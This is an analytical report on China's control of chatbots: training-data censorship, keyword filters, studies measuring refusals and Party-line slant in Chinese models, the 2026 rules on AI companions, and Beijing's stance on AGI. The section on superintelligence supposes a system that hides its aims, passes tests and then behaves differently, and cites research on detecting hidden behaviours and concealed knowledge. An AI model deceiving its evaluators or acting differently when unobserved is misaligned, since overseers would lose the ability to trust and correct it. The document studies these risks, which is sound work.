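The developer has already tried to keep most accounts of the Nobel laureate's life out of the training data. TC260 forbids training on information that the state blocks online. A draft companion standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, treats removing criticism of Party rule as part of making data safe. But developers want foreign text because it improves their models, and no filter catches every mention of him. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) finds that censored Chinese models still contain facts that they withhold from users.

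Developers next tune the model by training it further on examples of good and bad answers. At least one person has to review each example meant to make the model safer. The 2025 standard also suggests that companies use the test questions to improve the model and then test it again. A high score might then show only that the model had learned those questions, but the practice makes sense for a censor because it trains the model to give approved answers on the subjects most likely to come up.

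When the question arrives, software outside the model checks it against a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the political group. Companies should update the list every week, so they can censor a new scandal within days, long before they could retrain a model. The filter may stop the question before it reaches the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) put 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, through the company's programming interface in early 2025. In some cases the interface returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

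The person in Shanghai may rephrase the request and try again. Under the 2024 document, a company was supposed to act, for instance by suspending the service, after a user entered three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets companies set their own limit but requires them to tell users what it is. If a company finds that someone is using its chatbot for illegal activity, the Measures require it to keep the records and report the matter. Chinese internet accounts are tied to a verified identity, so police can use a conversation log to identify the user. Even a model that runs offline on a phone has to check its output for keywords and keep a safety log, which the phone can upload when it reconnects.

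### How much Chinese models censor

The best comparison so far is Pan and Xu's peer-reviewed study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations with each. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked, and events that censors had deleted from social media. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent.

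Chinese chatbots censor through incomplete and false answers as well as refusals. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses missed the essential facts completely, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A user who knows nothing about Liu would have no reason to doubt this, whereas a refusal at least suggests that there is something to hide.

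Pan and Xu also asked about 30 less sensitive topics, and the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. If the gap arose because Chinese models were worse or were designed for different customers, it should have been about as large on these topics. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove the regulations caused the censorship. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect, refused least, which fits the idea that the regulations were the cause. But it is a single model, and it differs from the other three in many ways besides its release date.

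In September 2025, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, evaluated three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Its political test had 190 questions, according to the trade site iHLS. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in only 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones. CAISI had an interest in the result because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Pan and Xu's independent work is consistent with CAISI's finding.

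Researchers disagree about how much the language of a question affects Chinese chatbots' answers. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its answers agreed with about 26 percent of Party talking points in Chinese and only 7 percent in English. But *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a test of three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts, found nearly identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. The results may differ because the tests used different models and questions, or because the chatbots' operators added filters that work in every language.

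Some of the language gap has nothing to do with Chinese developers. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Decades of censorship have shaped the Chinese text that all developers train on. In Pan and Xu's data, though, the language of a question mattered much less than where the model was made.

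Counting refusals may also soon become a poor way to measure censorship. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) compared small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, using 32 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects and 32 matching ones on Western events, such as the Tiananmen killings and the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio. Over three generations of Qwen, refusals fell from 25 percent to zero, while the answers became more slanted towards the Party's account. The size of the change in slant is uncertain because another AI model scored it, and Frank found that such AI judges report political evasion two to three times as often as human readers do. One would expect a change in this direction from a test that penalises needless refusals.

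### What remains when someone downloads the model

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids the operator's filter, the log and the threat of suspension, but not the effects of training and tuning. *R1dacted* (2025) studied censorship in R1's weights and collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13 percent of them. Some of this difference arises because the prompts were selected for being censored by R1, but it is large enough to suggest that much of R1's censorship came from its later training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's censorship also passes to smaller models that developers train on its output, which an outside filter could not explain.

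*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing two versions of Qwen2.5, the base model before tuning and the finished product. Researchers trained the base model to reproduce the finished model's internal activity on harmless questions. The two then matched on other subjects too, but differed sharply on sensitive Chinese politics. The same experiment with Meta's Llama 2 found no such difference on Chinese politics. So Alibaba's tuning had changed how Qwen handles these subjects in particular, although the experiment can't show what the developers intended.

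Outsiders can undo at least part of this. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes altered versions of R1 that answer political questions and largely keep their scores on standard tests. But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official point of view. Both findings can be right if refusals are easier to remove than slant. An engineer can see when a model refuses, but needs to know the history to notice that an answer leaves something out.

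For Beijing, the weights are the least dependable part of the control system. A foreign user who downloads the model gets only the controls its makers built into it, and can try to remove them.

### Would the same method work on a superintelligence?

Nobody has tried to censor a system much more capable than people, so any answer is conjecture from weaker models.

A model that reasons well may be hard to censor, partly because it could work out forbidden facts from permitted ones. Suppose a user asks the model to estimate excess deaths from China's published population figures, without mentioning the famine of 1959 to 1961. A competent answer would reveal tens of millions of deaths. To prevent this, the developer would have to make the model worse at demography or train it to recognise when a calculation would lead to a forbidden result. The more subjects a model masters, the more ways it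 has to derive forbidden facts. A model that relied on the official account in its reasoning would also be a poor adviser, since officials who want to prevent the next famine need to know what caused the last one.

There is already some evidence that political controls make Chinese models less useful. CEIAS asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition movements and minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese official messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the country they were asked about. *Six misconceptions about large language models* notes that DeepSeek's R1 may stop reasoning step by step when one part of a longer question is sensitive. A business that wants a report on Indonesian politics would consider both behaviors defects.

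But the models of 2025 and 2026 don't support the stronger claim that skill and censorship are incompatible. R1 was strong at mathematics and programming and gave party-line answers. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, and CAISI found its Chinese-language answers about as censored as those of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. CAISI later judged DeepSeek V4, released in 2026, to be about eight months behind the leading American models. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips, so the content rules can account for only part of that modest gap.

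Censorship does so little harm to a model's abilities because the model only has to repeat the official account or say nothing. The facts stay in its weights, available for other tasks. Developers can also keep the model from reasoning about a forbidden subject. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined 300 of R1's responses and found that the model had skipped its visible reasoning in almost every refusal. When R1 was made to skip that reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three, so the skipping accompanies censorship but doesn't cause much of it.

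Chinese developers compete partly on how well their models give the official account. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) found that C-Eval and CMMLU, two of the standard Chinese tests of general ability, include questions about the officially correct view of China's political system. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have all advertised high scores on these tests.

The argument from reasoning is therefore strong if a state wants a superintelligence to believe falsehoods, but weak if the state only wants it to keep quiet in public. A superintelligence that obeyed its operator could probably censor itself better than today's models do, because it would understand where a series of innocent-looking questions was leading. Clever users would still get through sometimes, but China's censorship has never needed to stop everyone. The test's 90 percent pass mark allows some failures,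 and the authorities can use the log to help deal with the users responsible.

That tolerance would be disastrous if the danger came from the system itself. A chatbot that gives one forbidden answer in ten embarrasses its owner, but a superintelligence that ignored even one important order might give nobody a chance to correct it. The tests also cover only a model's written answers, which are a poor guide to what it would do if it were running a power grid. A system that hid its aims, as Tegmark fears, could give the approved answers in a test and behave differently afterwards. Human examiners might not notice, especially at companies that treat safety as compliance with rules rather than a research priority, as Asia Society reports they generally do.

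Political tuning might even make a very capable system harder to control. It rewards a model for giving users answers that contradict what it has learned, and researchers on AI deception worry about this sort of behaviour. No one has shown that political tuning also makes a model more likely to deceive its operators. But *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses Chinese models because they conceal information, and tests ways to extract it. Leaders who wanted to keep control of a superintelligence would need such methods to work on their own system, including on the subjects they had trained it to conceal.

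## The 2026 rules on human-like AI services

The Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI companions such as virtual girlfriends and imitation pop stars. They add to China's 2023 rules on what a chatbot may say by dealing with how attached people may become to one. The CAC issued them on 10 April with four other bodies, including the NDRC and the police ministry. The measures are useful evidence because a government confident that it can censor an AI might still not want it to replace people's friends, families or officials.

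### Which services count

The final rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and offer sustained emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. They do not cover customer service, factual questions, work assistants, teaching or scientific research unless these involve sustained emotional interaction.

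The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft of December 2025 had neither the word "sustained" nor the list of exemptions. Singer and Sheehan (2026) point out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the draft could have covered nearly every chatbot, since most will respond emotionally if a user wants them to. They describe a test proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write China's technical standards. Under this test, a conversation is emotional if it meets two of three conditions: the system reads the user's emotions, the reading changes its answers, and it replies in a consistently empathetic style. A homework helper that noticed a pupil's frustration and slowed down would meet the first two, so the conversation would count as emotional.

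The final wording makes that result less likely, but it is still hard to say whether the rules cover a general chatbot when someone talks to it about their divorce every evening. Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, a legal commentary on the rules, warns that even a product sold as a work assistant could be covered if it remembers an employee's moods between sessions and expresses feelings of its own.

### What companies must do

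Companies may not flatter users excessively, make them emotionally dependent in ways that damage their real relationships, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. They also may not make it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or get users addicted. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and repeat this prominently to anyone who seems to be becoming dependent. After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind users how long they have been on it. When a user asks to leave, it must end the conversation without trying to delay them.

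If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly about to attempt suicide, or is losing a large amount of money, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It can collect these contact details at registration.

Companies may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and they need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. Parents must be able to receive warnings, see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

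All users can copy or delete their conversations. Companies may not share these conversations with third parties without consent, unless the law provides otherwise, and they need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information.

Most of the political requirements were already in the 2023 rules. Forbidden content includes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of its history that it rejects. A company must also send the provincial CAC office a safety assessment when it launches a service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

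### What changed after the draft

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of suicide | A human takes over the conversation and the company contacts the family | The company intervenes and contacts the family, with no human takeover required |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual relatives or partners; consent for other services under 14 |
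| Older people | No imitation of their relatives | No such ban |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all of them | Separate consent for sensitive personal information only |
| Serious safety risks | Restrict or cut off a user who poses one, and report to the authorities | Restrict or stop a service that poses one, with no duty to report |
| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

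Companies gained most from the change on training data. Singer and Sheehan had predicted this change because nearly all companies improve their models with users' conversations, and a general consent requirement would have slowed China's AI industry. There was also a good reason to drop the human takeover requirement. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a crisis could get worse if a stranger suddenly appeared in a conversation the user thought was private.

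The draft also said the state should prevent "abuse and loss of control" (*shikong*) of these services. The final text removes that phrase and adds the formula about development and security, as the final chatbot rules did in 2023. *Shikong* here almost certainly meant companion apps becoming unmanageable, so its removal is weak evidence about any fear of a machine takeover.

Although the CAC made some concessions to industry, it also tightened the rules. Besides the fines and the stricter protection of minors, it lengthened the draft's list of forbidden political content, adding, for example, historical nihilism and content that sets social groups against each other.

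### How the companies responded

The companies behind three of China's largest chatbots withdrew their custom characters rather than adapt them. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao in June. In early July, ByteDance announced that it would remove them from Doubao on July 15. Alibaba announced that month that it would disable Qwen's human-like and user-made agents on July 10 and its other agent functions by July 15. Doubao has over 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*.

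Doubao told users only that it was adjusting the product, but state media confirmed that the companies were complying with the rules, according to The Next Web's *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). Users protested, mainly about losing their chat histories. Doubao gave them until 15 October to view their old data.

Users had made many characters of the kind the rules targeted. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* lists virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop idols among the most popular. But users had also made tutors and assistants, which the rules mostly exempt, so the companies removed more than they had to. They probably did so because anyone could create a character with a few sentences, and the companies would have had to keep checking whether each tutor had started acting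 as a companion. The maximum fine, roughly $28,000, would matter little to ByteDance, but the CAC can also order a company to stop offering a service.

Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, and Mondaq reports that other companies have also moved their characters to dedicated apps, where they can handle compliance in one place. Adults in China can therefore still have a virtual girlfriend, but they are less likely to find one in the assistant people use for work and homework.

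### Consumer protection, or fear of a rival?

Most of these rules have close parallels in democracies. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, also requires companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to take measures against self-harm. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, an American companion app, 5 million euros in 2025, partly for failing to check users' ages. Singer and Sheehan write that Chinese policy discussions often cite the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the American service Character.AI. They think China's rules may resemble California's because Chinese officials often study American rules and borrow from them. A Chinese rule that also appears in Californian law isn't good evidence of a specifically authoritarian motive.

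The other reading is that the state will not let a private system compete with it, or with the family, for people's attachment and trust. The best support for this is the ban on making it a goal to replace social contact. The ban protects adults as well as children, and it applies even if the user is happier with the machine. Mondaq's summary of the Californian law includes no similar ban, and the break reminders it describes are for minors, whereas China's are for everyone. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, see the rules as part of a widening of regulators' focus from content to AI's effects on psychology, behaviour and social relationships. They link the rules to new ethics reviews, standards for humanoid robots and draft rules on digital humans.

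The political clauses are weak evidence that officials think affection for a machine is politically dangerous. The ban on inciting subversion, for example, applies to every public chatbot in China.

The rules also allow things that are hard to explain if the state fears such affection. They encourage companies to develop companions for older people, children and people with special needs. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, note that the State Council's AI Plus policy calls for faster development of companion apps. The CAC had a reason to ban virtual partners for adults, because China's population is shrinking and the government wants more people to marry, but it did not ban them. It also dropped companies' duty to report dangerous users, which a government looking for disloyalty would have wanted to keep. That concession is limited, because the 2023 rules still require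 companies to report illegal activity.

A companion app wouldn't obviously threaten the Party. The Party has usually worried about attachments that bring people together, as in churches, independent unions and fan clubs. A man who spends his evenings talking to a censored chatbot isn't organising anyone, and the operator has a record of what he said. The danger would be greater if tens of millions of people trusted one company's system and it could influence them all at once. The user thresholds for safety assessments are consistent with that worry, but also with an ordinary decision to inspect the largest services first.

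Consumer protection therefore explains most of the text, and fear of a political rival is at most a secondary motive. But the Chinese state also claims a say in how people spend their time and with whom, which is a separate motive from censorship. In 2021 it limited minors to about three hours of online games a week, even though censors had already approved the games. The companion rules extend this kind of supervision to AI, and partly to adults. According to AFPBB News' *中国で7月から未成年者への仮想パートナー提供などのサービスを厳禁へ*, Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University in Beijing, said that such services should supplement people's existing emotional ties, not simply replace them.

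### Agents that act for their users

In Chinese apps, "agent" often means a custom character, but it can also mean software that carries out tasks for its user, such as buying train tickets, answering email or moving money. A single mistake by this kind of software can do far more damage than one by a virtual companion. Yet if the software offers no sustained emotional interaction, the companion rules don't apply to it, and its maker has to comply only with China's other laws on data, payments and AI.

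The final text also encourages research into electronic signatures and authorisation, which the draft had not mentioned. The clause is vague, but software would need something like this to sign or approve things for its owner. These rules, at least, are stricter about AI that people become emotionally attached to than about AI that acts in their name. That makes sense if the authorities regard task-performing agents as a source of economic growth. It also suggests that the drafters were not thinking about human control over AI.

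### A much more capable assistant in every household

A superintelligent household assistant would probably combine the two, acting for the family and knowing its members well. The companion rules would then apply to it, but they assume that a company makes people dependent through flattery or manipulation. A superintelligence could make people dependent by giving them good advice. If a family asked it about an illness, a school or a quarrel with a neighbour and did well each time, they would have no reason to complain of manipulation, and a reminder every two hours would do little to reduce their trust.

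A widely trusted AI assistant would be a more serious problem for the Party than a virtual girlfriend, even if it refused to discuss politics. Suppose a farmer asks whether the compensation a local government has offered for his land is fair, and the assistant correctly tells him that it is below the legal rate. He now trusts the assistant's advice more than the officials'. If millions of people had the same experience, officials would lose authority even though the assistant had broken no content rules.

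The leadership might also see an opportunity in this trust. If people trusted an assistant, it could promote official policy much better than a newspaper, and the rules restrain companies but do not limit what the government may ask of them. The rules also require companies to recognise distress and dependence, so an assistant in every home would have to monitor its users' emotions. Companies may share conversations where the law provides for it, and Chinese law requires them to help the police. Leaders who believed they could control such an assistant might therefore welcome it as a hosted service, though not as open weights.

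The state's control over hosted services depends heavily on being able to switch them off, as the events of July 2026 showed. Companies withdrew popular features from apps with hundreds of millions of users at a few days' notice, and the users mostly complained about their lost chats. It would be much harder to withdraw an assistant that managed people's money, medicine and work, and the more useful a household superintelligence became, the harder it would be for the leadership to shut it down.

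## The AI Plus policy, the Five-Year Plan and the dispute over AGI

Four months before the CAC drafted its rules on AI companions, China's cabinet told every province and ministry to spread AI through almost all of economic and social life. It did so in its AI Plus opinion, a form of guidance that lower officials have to act on. The opinion covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation, and the NDRC coordinates the work. The State Council (2025) wants AI agents and a "new generation" of smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027, on the way to its 90 percent target for 2030. By 2035, it wants China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

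The State Council didn't define the penetration rate, so it is unclear whether a household with one smart speaker counts. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati considers the numbers aspirational and says they serve to show Party officials and companies where Beijing wants them to put their effort. Officials who hope for promotion have a reason to set higher targets. Chongqing's December 2025 plan set a target of over 70 percent for 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and over 80 percent for 2027.

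Much of the opinion concerns ordinary people. The State Council wants health assistants that everyone can use, AI study partners and virtual teachers, AI services in villages, and AI courses at every level of education. It also wants AI to provide companionship and emotional comfort, uses the CAC later restricted. People would get most of this through hosted services, but the State Council also supports open-source AI, which for models usually means open weights, and encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to it.

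The State Council also expects AI to strengthen the state. Officials are to use it for early warning in public security and to identify online information more precisely. The risks listed in its AI Plus opinion are opaque models, false answers and biased algorithms. The opinion doesn't list superintelligence as a risk or mention AGI.

### Half a sentence on AGI

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, mentions AGI. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved it in March 2026. DigiChina notes that it is the first such plan since today's kind of AI became popular and since the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026) counts more than fifty mentions of AI in the plan, nearly five times as many as in the 2021 plan.

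Most of those passages are about using AI. In its proposal for the plan, the Party told the drafters to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications" (translated in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*), and they kept the phrase in the final text. According to China Daily's *15th Five-Year Plan*, officials expect AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan (about $1.47 trillion).

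The passage on AGI is short. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), translates it as a commitment to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The same sentence encourages work on four other technologies:

- multimodal AI, which handles images and sound as well as text;
- AI agents;
- embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world;
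- swarm intelligence, in which many systems work together.

The next sentence turns to "general-purpose large models" and models for particular industries.

The Chinese term that Qian translates as AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general-purpose or in general use, so the phrase can mean either AGI or AI that isn't limited to one task. In 2017 the second meaning was the natural one, because the famous AI systems of the time each did one thing. AlphaGo, for example, had beaten a champion at the board game Go but couldn't translate text. China's national AI plan of that year used the term once, in passing, for a line of research on mathematical models and theories.

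The term stayed ambiguous for years. After the Politburo used it in 2023, the *People's Daily* contrasted it with "specialised" AI. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) takes this as evidence that officials meant general-purpose AI. But the article he quotes also calls the technology "strong AI" and describes it as drawing inferences the way people do, which is close to AGI. In April 2025 the state think tank CCID (2025) still used the term for an industry whose size it measured by the market for large language models. Those models were already on sale, so CCID was not reserving the term for a distant goal.

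The 2026 text is harder to read that way. If 通用人工智能 meant general-purpose models, the government would be exploring paths to something the next sentence treats as already existing. By then, industrial officials also had a separate, settled term for such models. Their policy on AI in manufacturing calls for the "deep application of three to five general purpose large models" in factories, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Qian concludes that AGI and large models are now separate tracks, and she is probably right, although the plan doesn't define AGI.

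But "explore" is a weak verb for a Five-Year Plan. For computer chips, the same plan calls for "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs". Its list of AI breakthroughs to pursue covers chips, basic software, the interpretability of algorithms and data security, but not AGI. The plan does list a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" under brain research, so the planners may see general intelligence partly as a long-term scientific problem.

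*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on a discussion site, argues that the plan's drafters probably didn't understand what AGI would mean, because the passage on it takes up less than half a sentence in some 140 pages. But they may have understood it and thought it was far off, or disagreed with each other and settled on a phrase that committed them to little.

### Is Beijing racing?

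Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that China wasn't racing to build AGI. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* reports that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. These advisers saw current methods as a promising step, but probably not enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, that it was unclear whether they considered it desirable, and that there was no sign of a state crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb.

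Rinehart (2025) had reached the same view in *China's AI Strategy*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, from the official summary of a Politburo study session on AI that April. State television's headline called for an "application-oriented" approach, and Xi talked about industry, data and computing infrastructure. Rinehart also cites a report that most delegates at the legislature's 2024 meeting considered AGI remote from China's economic reality. A year earlier, some delegates had supported an AGI moonshot. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) adds that Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products such as cars and phones.

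Official statements can mislead, so Chan suggests looking at what the government does. A state racing to AGI would import as many advanced American chips as it could, take over and pool the computing power of companies like Alibaba and Tencent, and stop companies from giving their best models away. When he wrote, in February 2026, Beijing was doing none of these. The third point now supports his view less strongly, because the ministries' draft export controls of October 2026 would bring AI models into the licensing system.

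Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) made the opposite case a month after the first article in The Wire China. It describes a network of state-backed AGI research. Its best example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city government and two national ministries. The institute aims to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is AGI however the term is translated. In April 2025, Shanghai started a programme that named five branches of AGI research, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

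Jamestown also points out that a government that promotes adoption may still want AGI, because adoption brings in revenue and political backing that can support frontier research. Much of the evidence cited against a Chinese interest in AGI shows only an interest in adoption.

But much of Jamestown's other evidence depends on the translation of 通用人工智能. Jamestown treats measures Beijing's city government issued in 2023 as the first local policy to make AGI an achievable goal. Chan finds that the same measures use the words for AI and AGI almost interchangeably. Jamestown also claims that the AI Plus opinion made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but the benchmark counts devices and agents, which need not involve AGI.

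Qian's position falls between the two. She describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is Silicon Valley slang for being convinced that AGI is close and will change everything. In her account, the pressure to pursue AGI comes from below the top leadership. According to Qian, Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session, thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act in them and adjust to them. The technologies named in the Five-Year Plan closely match what leading Chinese scientists had already called the path to AGI. These scientists have evidently got their vocabulary into the plan, but it is less clear that they have persuaded Xi. Qian also notes that the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI.

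Many American researchers expect superintelligence to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Qian points out that Chinese laboratories are working on similar things under other names, which weakens any argument from official wording. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that feeds records of its agents' work back into training, and claimed that it had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, a Chinese company that its peers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", she says. The developers reported both figures themselves, but companies have a business reason to automate programming whether or not they believe in AGI.

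By September 2026, The Wire China had also published the opposing view. The new article called it a misconception that Beijing's focus on economic growth meant China was "not AGI-pilled", and cited two strong new Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. These models are good evidence that Chinese companies care about the frontier, but weaker evidence about the leadership, because it didn't build them.

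Part of the disagreement is over what counts as pursuing AGI. A government can fund AGI institutes and put AGI in a plan without treating it as a race. The sceptics have the better evidence that China had no crash programme, at least up to early 2026, but the Five-Year Plan has made it hard to argue that AGI isn't a state aim at all. American Affairs suggests that the central government hasn't chosen a single approach and is supporting several at once, which fits the evidence on both questions. It also says there are new reasons to think Party officials take superintelligence seriously, but cites only Qian's article for this.

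### Company heads and the leadership

China's AI executives talk about AGI much more openly than its officials do. In a 2024 interview Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin says he named his company Moonshot because reaching AGI was a moonshot. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, went furthest. In a September 2025 speech, he said that AGI was certain and was only a starting point, to be followed by a superintelligence that surpasses humans and improves itself.

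These men also have a commercial interest in AGI. Alibaba rents out computing power, and demand for it would rise sharply if Wu were right. Zhang Peng, who runs Z.ai, gave one of his best-known interviews on AGI shortly before the company went public. Other prominent figures disagree, including Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, who argues that China should use AI to solve practical problems of development and leave the philosophical questions to the Americans.

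Xi has said nothing comparable to Wu's speech. At the April 2025 session he described AI as a strategic technology that would lead a new industrial revolution, according to Chan, and did not mention AGI. In his July 2026 speech he put more emphasis on keeping AI under control. Xi met Liang in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang later met the founder of MiniMax, but leaders may hold such meetings simply because they value successful companies.

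The leadership's silence about Wu's speech may be stronger evidence of its views. In 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant less than two weeks after Jack Ma, who founded both companies, had criticised them in public. After that, Wu would probably not have announced superintelligence as the industry's destination if he had thought the idea was taboo. Officials may have taken the speech for salesmanship, but if they had been as alarmed by superintelligence as Tegmark supposes, they would probably have told a company of Alibaba's size to stop promoting it.

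Chan observes that Chinese executives rarely give the very short timelines for AGI that are common in California, and don't expect the first country to reach it to win everything. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued at a conference in Beijing that Chinese teams quickly copy and sometimes surpass a technology once someone has shown that it works. On that view, it makes sense to let American companies pay for the false starts. That approach would be a disastrous mistake if the first AGI could improve itself so fast that nobody caught up.

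### Lack of desire or lack of means?

China spends far less on computing than the United States. The four largest American cloud companies had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 when Brookings compared the two countries. Guizhou, a province that is one of China's main data-centre hubs, should have computing power this year equal to about 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. American Affairs puts that at roughly a quarter of what Elon Musk's company xAI has at a single site in Memphis.

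American chip controls explain much of this gap. So does a lack of money, since Chinese companies have less to spend and many local governments are short of cash. A government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't get the chips would also focus on efficient models and factory robots. To tell whether Beijing lacks the means to pursue AGI or the desire, one has to look for cases in which it could have obtained more computing power for frontier research and chose not to.

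When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. Arcesati expects a compromise in which China uses foreign chips for the most advanced tasks while Huawei and others catch up. Even so, a leadership that expected AGI within two years, and thought the first to get it would dominate, should have bought every chip on offer and put off protecting Huawei.

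The choice is better evidence of when China's leaders want AGI than of whether they want it. Leaders who want AGI in the 2030s, and who fear that Washington will cut off their chips again, would have good reason to accept slower progress now in exchange for their own supply. The government plans up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in extra subsidies for chipmakers, according to a Bloomberg report that Arcesati cites. That money would help factories and phone makers, but it would also remove the main obstacle to training larger models.

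In July 2025, Xi complained to local officials, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. This is another sign that he didn't feel rushed. He was objecting to waste and duplication, which a wartime leader might also do, but it would be an odd complaint from a leader trying to develop AI as fast as possible.

The absence of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI is weak evidence that China isn't racing to build it, because the United States doesn't have one either. In the United States, private companies with enormous amounts of capital compete with each other, while the government helps them with chips, energy and permits. China could compete in the same way without a secret state laboratory.

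The shortage of advanced chips may also have changed what Chinese researchers believe. Many of them expect AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world. Qian points out that this theory suits a country with few advanced chips and a huge manufacturing industry, just as the American theory suits a country with plenty of chips. The researchers may still believe it sincerely. If China's chip supply improved, some of them might come to favour bigger data centres.

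### What the plans commit Beijing to

The AI Plus opinion settles part of the question about access. Beijing wants nearly everyone in China to use AI, mostly through hosted services that follow the content rules, and it also supports publishing open weights. Few Chinese policies are clearer, and local officials' careers depend partly on carrying this one out.

Neither the opinion nor the Five-Year Plan commits the state to building a superintelligence or offering one to the public, but neither rules it out. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos in people, which shows that it can forbid a technology it finds unacceptable. By contrast, the plan endorses research on AGI, and Wu, among others, expects AGI to lead to superintelligence.

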